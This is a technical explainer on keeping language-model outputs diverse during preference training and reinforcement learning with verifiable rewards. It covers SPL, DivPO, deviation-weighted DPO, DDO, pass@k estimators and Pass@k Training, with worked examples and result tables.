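Suppose someone has already trained a model with DPO and reached its optimum, $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$. The SPL optimum with the same β is

$$\pi_{\text{SPL}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

This has the same form as temperature, with α/β in place of $T$, but it applies to the probability of a complete answer. Ordinary temperature rescales the probabilities at each token without regard to what follows.

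Raising the token temperature can change which answer is most likely, while raising the whole-answer temperature always keeps the original ranking. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Sm" 60% of the time and otherwise answers "Ash". After "Sm", it writes "oky" 80% of the time and completes each of ten other names, such as "Smudge", 2% of the time. "Smoky" then has a probability of 48%, and "Ash" has 40%. A token temperature of 2 flattens the choice after "Sm" so much that "Smoky" falls to 21%, while "Ash" rises to 45%. A whole-answer temperature of 2 gives "Smoky" 29% and "Ash" 26%.

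The ranking that Slocum and colleagues emphasize doesn't guarantee readable text. If a garbled answer is a million times less likely than a fluent one under DPO, a whole-answer temperature of 2 makes it only a thousand times less likely, and there are far more possible garbled answers than fluent ones. SPL probably benefits because its DPO-style loss compares only answers in the training data, which are mostly fluent. Training can then even out the probabilities of fluent answers without doing the same for strings of random tokens.

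### What SPL gains and what it costs

To test SPL on conversation, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on HH-RLHF. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 held-out prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. In all nine plots, SPL offered a better tradeoff than DPO with a raised token temperature. It also beat samplers that cut off unlikely tokens in six of the nine.

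At token temperatures above 1.5, nearly all the DPO model's answers were incoherent. SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even with α/β = 11, but its output could still include details that made little sense. In one of the two example stories at α/β = 2, a doctor's sister lies unconscious while someone called Brenden "flickered in her thoughts", for no clear reason.

In the mathematics experiment, Slocum and colleagues used a Mistral-7B model that had gone through SFT and sampled 128 attempts at each problem. They took the problems from GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and sorted them by difficulty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

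| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy, 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K medium, 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K hard, 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH medium, 128 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH hard, 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

SPL helps only on the hard problems, and only after many attempts. On easy GSM8K problems, it lowers single-attempt accuracy by ten points. Of the four settings, α/β = 1.2 is the best on hard MATH problems and the worst on hard GSM8K problems. Each dataset has just 200 problems, so a gap of a few points is only a handful of problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top candidate, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

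Hard problems benefit from variety because of the shape of the pass@k curve. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-q)^N$. At 128 attempts, raising $q$ from 0.5% to 1% lifts this chance from 47% to 72%, whereas lowering $q$ from 30% to 20% changes it very little. A method that lowers $q$ on easy problems and raises it slightly on hard ones can therefore solve more problems overall, provided that something can recognize the correct attempt.

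SPL also improved calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a 70% probability. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the SFT model more overconfident, while SPL made it better calibrated than it was before preference training, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This is a weak argument for SPL over ordinary temperature, because Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that token temperature already works well when the answer is a single letter.

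### Other divergences in DPO

Another way to change the loss is to replace the reverse KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference model. Many such measures have the form $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(u(y))$, where $u(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $f$ is a convex function. At the optimum, an answer's reward equals $\beta f'(u(y))$ plus a constant, so $f'(u)$ takes the place of $\log u$ in DPO's loss. For forward KL, $f(u)=-\log u$ and $f'(u)=-1/u$, which gives

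$$L_{\text{fwd}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

The first ratio grows quickly as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, so a moderate drop in that probability is enough to satisfy the loss. In the "Smoky" and "Gravel" example with β = 0.1, "Gravel" still makes up 3.5% of the answers under forward KL, but only one in a million under reverse KL. With β = 0.01, its share under forward KL falls to 0.4%.

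In *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained DPO models with several of these measures. Reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity and lower accuracy, according to the summary by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). Slocum and colleagues tried the same family of measures on Mistral-7B-Instruct but could go no further than forward KL, because measures that protected the reference model's answers more strongly produced incoherent text.

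### Choosing rare answers that are good

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues developed at Meta, keeps DPO's loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, it samples a pool of answers from the model and scores them with a reward model. Answers scoring near the top of the pool's range form a "chosen" set, and those near the bottom form a "rejected" set. A setting ρ determines how much of the range each set covers. DivPO then trains the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the chosen set to the most common answer in the rejected set.

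The table shows an invented pool of responses to a request to name a grey cat. Rewards range from 0.10 to 0.90, so with ρ = 25% the chosen set contains responses with rewards of 0.70 or more, and the rejected set contains those with 0.30 or less.

| Answer | Probability under the model | Reward | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky | 45% | 0.90 | chosen |
| Ash | 25% | 0.85 | chosen |
| Gravel | 1% | 0.75 | chosen |
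| Mittens | 12% | 0.50 | neither |
| Cat | 6% | 0.20 | rejected |
| Thursday | 0.1% | 0.10 | rejected |

Ordinary DPO would usually pair the highest-reward response with the lowest, which raises the probability of "Smoky" relative to "Thursday". The model already favors "Smoky" and rarely outputs "Thursday", so this pair mostly reinforces its existing behavior. DivPO instead raises the probability of "Gravel" relative to "Cat". It never penalizes "Smoky" for being common, because "Smoky" isn't in the rejected set, and it doesn't directly penalize "Thursday", which is bad but rare.

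DivPO can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how often its words occur in the pool, or by asking another language model. It can also draw new pools as training goes on. Then, if "Gravel" becomes more common than "Ash", "Ash" becomes more likely to be chosen. This feedback keeps any one good answer from dominating, whereas ordinary DPO with fresh pools keeps rewarding the same top answer.

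Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before training, the model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. After training, they generated 10,000 people with each model and divided the number of different names by the number of correctly formatted answers, then did the same for cities and jobs. Averaged over the three, the result was 8.5% for DPO with fresh pools and 54.1% for the best version of DivPO. Both models formatted nearly every answer correctly.

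The DivPO model produced more than six times as many different attributes. The abstract reports this as 45.6% more diversity, but 45.6 is the gap in percentage points. The original model scored 24.1%, which overstates its diversity because fewer than half its answers had the right format, and fewer valid answers mean fewer chances to repeat a name.

In another task, models had to give five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The table shows the average number of different words across 16 answers (at most 80) and how often a reward model preferred an answer to one from the original Llama model.

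| Model | Different words | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

DivPO's ρ parameter lets developers choose how much quality to trade for variety. At ρ = 10%, DivPO gives 10% more variety than DPO with no loss of quality. The headline gain of 74.6% comes from ρ = 30%, where the win rate is 16 points lower, so the abstract's claim of similar win rates is overstated. At ρ = 50%, the reward model scores the original model's answers higher more than half the time.

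The gain shrinks in longer texts. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the five words each model suggested to the original Llama model and had it write a one-paragraph story using them. Stories based on words from DivPO with ρ = 30% contained 15% more distinct words than stories based on DPO's words. But in the examples for the title "The City of Lost Sounds", three of the four DivPO stories open with "In the City of Lost Sounds", and all four describe an atmospheric city full of echoes. The DPO stories do much the same with plainer vocabulary. No model in this test was trained to write varied stories, only to suggest varied words.

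### Learning more from unusual stories

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses complete stories from a Reddit forum where people post writing prompts and others reply with stories. Several people usually answer the same prompt, and readers' votes supply the preferences.

The method gives each story a deviation $\delta$, its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. It then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the deviation of the winning story:

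$$L_{\text{DDPO}}=\delta_w\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

Suppose three people write stories about a dog on the moon. Two write similar adventures, and the third writes about the dog's loneliness. The distance between the two adventures is 0.2, and the lonely story is 0.8 from each of them. A story's deviation is its average distance from the others, which is 0.5 for each adventure and 0.8 for the lonely story. A pair in which the lonely story is preferred therefore counts 1.6 times as much as a pair in which an adventure is preferred. With only two stories, the deviations would be equal, so the method needs at least three per prompt. Chung and colleagues applied the same weighting to ORPO, a relative of DPO that trains a base model directly, without a reference model.

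Weighting alone doesn't remove DPO's exaggeration of majorities. If the 20% of comparisons that "Gravel" wins count double, the weighted odds in favor of "Smoky" fall from 4:1 to 2:1. DPO with β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which still gives 1,024:1. The benefit in practice must come from training that stops well short of the optimum, where the heavily weighted stories have more influence on what the model learns.

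Chung and colleagues report that their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was about as diverse as the human-written stories and similar in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are both far larger. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that human raters preferred it to GPT-4o and to a model trained with ordinary DPO, on both quality and diversity. For the prompt "You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the smaller model's stories included bear princes and an underwater kingdom.

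The method also depends on many stories per prompt. With too few, quality fell, though a small change to the loss or better training stories fixed this. With enough, the model's writing matched the quality of ordinary DPO and DivPO. Part of the model's variety may come from the data, since a forum of human writers can supply plots that a language model would not sample.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups of answers instead of single answers, so training can favor a varied group of stories over a group whose stories are too alike. Comparing two single stories can't capture that difference. In the paper's fiction experiment, Llama 3-8B wrote stories that varied more in wording and meaning, and covered a broader range of genres, after training on groups of five than after training on single pairs.

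Most of these studies measure variety by vocabulary or embedding distance, which can miss similarities in structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data implicitly favor certain arcs and openings, and that training exploits and amplifies this bias. If so, a model trained with a loss that rewards unusual wording or distant embeddings could still write stories about different characters that open the same way and follow the same emotional arc.

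### Keeping several routes to success

Variety also matters for agents, language models that act step by step in an environment such as a website or a game. An agent that knows only one way to buy a laptop charger gets stuck if a page it relies on stops working. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train agents to keep several working ways to complete a task.

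Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) starts from a successful attempt and returns the environment to a point partway through. A stronger model proposes different actions from that point and plays each one out to the end. This produces a set of actions for the same situation, each labeled by whether it led to success.

DDO then sets a target distribution over the successful actions. It raises each action's probability under the reference model to a power $a$ between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting $a$ to 1 keeps the reference model's proportions, and setting it to 0 makes all successful actions equally likely. Ko and colleagues mostly use 0.5.

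Suppose the reference model searches by product name 64% of the time, browses by category 4% of the time, and clicks an advertisement 32% of the time. Only searching and browsing lead to a purchase, and their odds are 16 to 1. With $a=0.5$, the target odds are the square root of this, 4 to 1, so searching makes up 80% of the successful choices and browsing 20%.

For each pair of actions $u$ and $v$, let $m$ be the change in the log-odds of $u$ over $v$ from the reference model to the trained model, and let $m^*$ be the change needed to reach the target. In this example, the reference odds are 16 to 1 and the target odds are 4 to 1, so $m^*=\log 4-\log 16=-\log 4$. DDO minimizes the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of yes are $\sigma(\beta m^*)$ and $\sigma(\beta m)$. If one action succeeded and the other failed, DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss and keeps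 pushing them apart. If both succeeded, the loss is lowest when $m=m^*$, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ can't turn the 4-to-1 target into a million to one.

Ko and colleagues tested DDO on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in two grid-world games and WebShop, a simulated online store. They first trained the model with SFT on successful attempts. The table shows averages across the three environments. The last column is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of all attempts, including failures.

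| Training | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, rarity by probability | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| DPO, temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DDO was the only preference method to find more strategies per attempt than the SFT model at the standard temperature of 0.6. Much of that gain comes from succeeding more often. Dividing the last column by the success rate gives about 0.53 distinct strategies per success for DDO, 0.55 for SFT and 0.46 for DPO. This ratio slightly understates DDO's variety, because a model that succeeds more often is more likely to repeat a strategy. The results suggest that DDO raises the success rate while preserving the SFT model's variety, which DPO reduces.

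In Ko and colleagues' experiments, raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered its success rate by one point and brought it almost level with DDO in strategies per attempt. That small loss is weak support for their conclusion that a higher temperature recovers variety only by sacrificing success. DDO's clearer advantage is its nine-point lead in success rate.

The researchers also replaced one action in the middle of successful attempts and let each model continue from there. In one of the games, DDO still succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO and 70.1% for a version of DivPO. But DDO also has a higher overall success rate in that game (92%, against 84% for DPO), so the difference may reflect skill as much as a wider choice of routes.

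Two further tests support the design. Imitating the same successful actions, without comparisons or targets, gave nearly as many strategies but a success rate at least 24 points lower in the two games. In one game, $a=0.5$ did better than both a uniform target and the reference model's own proportions, so the reference model's preferences were useful even among successful actions. The main restriction is that DDO needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated store but often not with real purchases.

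### Flattening everything or spreading among acceptable answers

SPL and DDO can both replace the odds between two answers with their square root, SPL when α/β = 2 and DDO when $a=0.5$. SPL's optimum does this for every pair of answers, while DDO does it only for pairs in which both answers succeed. Suppose an aligned model suggests the name "Smoky" 90% of the time, "Ash" 9% and "Thursday", an unacceptable answer, 1%. The table compares flattening all three probabilities with flattening only those of the two acceptable names while holding "Thursday" at 1%.

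| Answer | Before | Flatten everything | Spread among acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Ash | 9% | 22% | 24% |
| Thursday | 1% | 7% | 1% |

Both approaches make "Ash" much more common, but flattening everything also makes "Thursday" seven times as likely. If the answer with a 1% probability were harmful, it would also become seven times as likely.

Forward KL, like SPL, does not select for quality, because it protects any answer the reference model gives. DivPO and DDO try to move probability only toward answers that meet a standard. Deviation weighting falls in between, because it gives extra weight only to winning stories, but a bad story can win against a worse one.

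Flattening doesn't require judging which answers are acceptable, so it can be used on contested questions, where any such judgment would favor one side. Selective methods depend on that judgment being right. This is easier for DDO, because a simulated purchase either succeeds or fails. DivPO relies on a reward model, and its preference for rare answers makes that model's mistakes more harmful. Suppose 30 answers pass the threshold, of which 29 are sensible and one is nonsense that the reward model has overrated. Ordinary DPO would choose the nonsense only if it had the highest score, whereas DivPO would choose it if it were the least likely of the 30, as nonsense often is.

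## What does training for the best of k attempts do?

RLVR avoids the errors of a reward model, but it may narrow a model in another way. Several studies have found that it raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k when k is large, so with hundreds of attempts per problem, the trained model solves fewer problems than the model it started from. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning must have this effect or has it only because of how developers usually run it. One proposed remedy rewards a group of k attempts if at least one is correct.

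### The case that RLVR narrows a model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

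The loss grew with training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR method. GRPO samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and includes results on 821 test problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
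|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose by another three points, while pass@256 fell by more than four, which was most of its total loss. At step 150, the loss in pass@256 was so small that the choice of algorithm could turn it into a gain. Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms in the paper, scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets.

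With 256 attempts, a base model could also guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck explains little of the base model's success on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

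The paper also makes the stronger claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning and only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those. The trained model's solutions were also highly predictable from the base model's probabilities, but this was measured on only two problems.

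Two simple fixes did not restore the trained model's pass@k to the base model's level. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which improved pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

SFT can cause the same pattern. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. By the end, one of the models put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. In a small experiment on GSM8K, further reinforcement learning sometimes lowered pass@k again.

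Dang and colleagues also prove two results about a simplified model that chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, GRPO ends up with a single good strategy, because whichever one training reinforces first becomes more likely to be sampled and reinforced again. With a KL penalty, the simpler algorithm REINFORCE keeps the good strategies in their original proportions, as the equal-reward result for $\pi^*$ predicts. Dang and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve without a loss of diversity, since averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

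### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but deny that this proves RLVR teaches nothing new. A model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others, and pass@256 shows only the net change. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

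Chance explains part of this movement. A problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and it may look newly solvable in the next test. The paper analyzes this noise separately, but a second experiment is more convincing because it compares totals. Training only on problems with no correct attempt among eight raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

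Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Averaged over two benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The late losses in Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation.

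The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most of the training weight to problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while plain policy-gradient training lowered it to 68.7%. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other two benchmarks the gain over the base model was under half a point, so the method mainly prevents losses. Its single-attempt accuracy is somewhat lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench.

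*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, another 2026 paper, also locates the losses in problems that the base model rarely solves. It uses an idealized model in which training settles on a wrong approach before a correct one is sampled. For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, eight attempts all fail 85% of the time.

Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the chain's length. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, and its pass@256 is 22%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts. One could call this sharpening, since the base model could already do every step, or a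 new ability, since the base model would usually fail even with 256 attempts.

Both sides agree that training needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that when every attempt at a problem fails, standard RLVR has no successful reasoning to reinforce, and proposes a curriculum to get past this limit. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behavior near the edge of its competence.

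In some newer results, the base model doesn't quickly overtake the trained model as the number of attempts grows. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score across five benchmarks from 19.2% to 42.6% at one attempt and from 62.7% to 69.4% at 32 attempts. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points to 7, so the base model might still overtake it with more attempts.

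The evidence supports a limited version of the original finding. After long training with few attempts per problem, the rarely solved problems that a model can no longer solve often outnumber those it newly solves, at least in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The experiments that changed which problems the models trained on show that this loss is avoidable, which is the main argument for rewarding attempts in groups.

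### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these choices contain only wrong ones. The share of choices with at least one correct attempt is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimator is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. With eight attempts, two of them correct, there are 70 possible groups of four. Fifteen contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate of pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%. The more obvious method of putting the observed success rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 68%, and it underestimates pass@k on average.

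Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that pass@k has no unbiased estimator when the number of attempts per problem, $n$, is smaller than $k$. Measuring pass@256 without bias therefore takes at least 256 attempts per problem.

### Rewarding groups of attempts

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure as a reward. In the simplest version of Pass@k Training, the model's attempts at a problem are split into separate groups of k. Every attempt in a group earns 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. This takes a lot of computation, because 32 attempts make only eight groups of four. The reward is also noisy, because a wrong attempt earns 1 if it happens to be grouped with a correct one.

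The final version considers every possible group at once and calculates each attempt's average result directly. This result is the attempt's advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces the attempt, or suppresses it if the number is negative. In ordinary GRPO, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. Pass@k Training does the same with the rewards of groups. For $N$ attempts with $c$ correct, the mean and standard deviation of the group rewards are

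$$\bar R=1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\bar R\,(1-\bar R)}$$

and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\bar R-\frac{\binom{N-c-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}\right)$$

Every group that contains a correct attempt succeeds, so a correct attempt gets the full advantage of a successful group. A group that contains a wrong attempt fails only when the other $k-1$ members are also wrong, and the last fraction is the share of the wrong attempt's groups that fail.

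If two of eight attempts are correct and groups have four attempts, 55 of the 70 possible groups contain a correct attempt. The mean group reward is therefore 0.786, and the standard deviation is 0.410. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.214/0.410, or +0.52. Of the 35 groups that include a given wrong attempt, 10 fail, so its advantage is (0.214 − 0.286)/0.410, or −0.17. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of correct attempts.

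| Correct attempts out of 8 | Ordinary GRPO: correct | Ordinary GRPO: wrong | Pass@4: correct | Pass@4: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

If five or more of the eight attempts are correct, at most three are wrong, so every group of four contains a success. All groups then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ordinary GRPO keeps training on the problem until all eight attempts are correct.

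Pass@4 advantages are smaller throughout, but a higher learning rate can make up for that. The important change is how training divides its effort between problems. The total size of a problem's eight advantages roughly measures that effort. Ordinary GRPO puts about 1.5 times as much effort into a problem with four correct attempts as into one with a single correct attempt, while Pass@4 training puts about half as much into the problem with four correct attempts as into the one with a single correct attempt.

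Chen, Qin and colleagues state that, with 32 attempts and k = 8, this effort peaks on problems where 25% of attempts are correct. By their formula, however, the peak is at 12.5%, and 25% is the value for k = 4. Both peaks are on harder problems than in ordinary GRPO, where the effort peaks at 50%.

### What Pass@k Training changed

Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The model in the last row received Pass@k Training first, then ordinary training.

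| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The small model improved much more than the large one. The most striking case was the cryptography puzzles, where its pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after Pass@k Training and 96.9% after both. The large model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone. Most likely, Pass@k Training helped the small model past a point where it had been stuck, and the large model was never stuck there. The combined method also adds a second phase of training, which may account for part of its lead.

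The benefit carried over to problems outside the training data. On KORBench, another reasoning test, the 7B model's pass@k was 45.9% before training, 45.6% after ordinary training and 63.5% after Pass@k Training.

Pass@k Training also kept the model's outputs more varied than ordinary training did. The entropy of the model's token probabilities fell to a low level under ordinary training, but under Pass@k Training it stayed fairly high and began to rise after about 200 steps. In maze problems, Chen, Qin and colleagues measured the share of different answers among the model's wrong attempts. This share stayed flat under ordinary training and was higher under Pass@k Training. A model that varies its wrong answers is more likely to succeed on a later attempt than one that repeats the same mistake.

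Rewarding wrong attempts at random made both pass@1 and pass@k worse. The researchers tested this because the simplest version of the method sometimes rewards wrong attempts, so these gains could have come from randomness. They gave a positive reward to 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong attempts, chosen without regard to groups, and both scores fell further as the percentage rose.

Entropy regularization rewards the model directly for spreading its probability more evenly. In the same experiments, the largest entropy bonus made training collapse, and smaller ones did worse than Pass@k Training. Unlike a group reward, which depends on at least one attempt being right, an entropy bonus encourages spread regardless of whether the answers are correct.

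### Crediting the attempt that made the difference

Walder and Karkhanis had derived a similar objective a few months earlier at Google DeepMind. In the version they used for their experiments, an attempt's credit in a group is the group's reward with the attempt minus its reward without it. A wrong attempt never changes the result, so it gets zero. A correct attempt gets credit only in groups where all the other attempts are wrong. Averaged over all groups, its weight is

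$$w=\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With eight attempts and k = 4, a correct attempt has a weight of 0.5 if it is the only one. If two are correct, each has a weight of 0.29, and if five are correct, each has 0.014. With six or more correct, the weight is zero because there aren't three wrong attempts to fill a group. *RSPO* (2025) derives the same weights in a different way, and so does *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), apart from a constant factor.

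The weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@k. Pass@k Training departs from that gradient by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives relatively more weight to easier problems.

Walder and Karkhanis tested their method on MATH with two open models. The table compares ordinary training (k = 1), training for the best of eight, and ordinary training with an entropy bonus.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
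|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | entropy bonus | 20.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | entropy bonus | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Training for the best of eight attempts raises pass@16 by five or six points but lowers pass@1 by about two, so group rewards can harm pass@1. Chen, Qin and colleagues claim that their method does not, but in their results the large model lost 0.7 points of pass@1 on the puzzles. Both papers propose switching objectives during training to avoid this loss. Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing k often gives a strong pass@1 and a higher pass@k.

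When rewards are scores instead of pass or fail, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected best score among k attempts. Group rewards then reinforce poor answers that share a group with an excellent one, a problem *RSPO* calls hitchhiking. Subtracting what the group would have earned without an attempt from that attempt's reward addresses this. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes refining this method with an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make training more stable.

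### Is this only a reweighting?

*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) describes pass@k objectives as question-level reweighting, because they scale every attempt at a problem by the same factor. This holds for eight attempts under pass@4. When two are correct, the advantages are +0.52 and −0.17, both 0.30 times the ordinary advantages. The factor is 0.38 when one is correct and 0.12 when four are.

The same result follows from calculus. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

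$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For one problem, the pass@k gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For k = 4, this factor is above 1 when the model solves the problem less than 37% of the time, and below 1 when it solves it more often. The factor changes the size of the gradient for that problem but not its direction.

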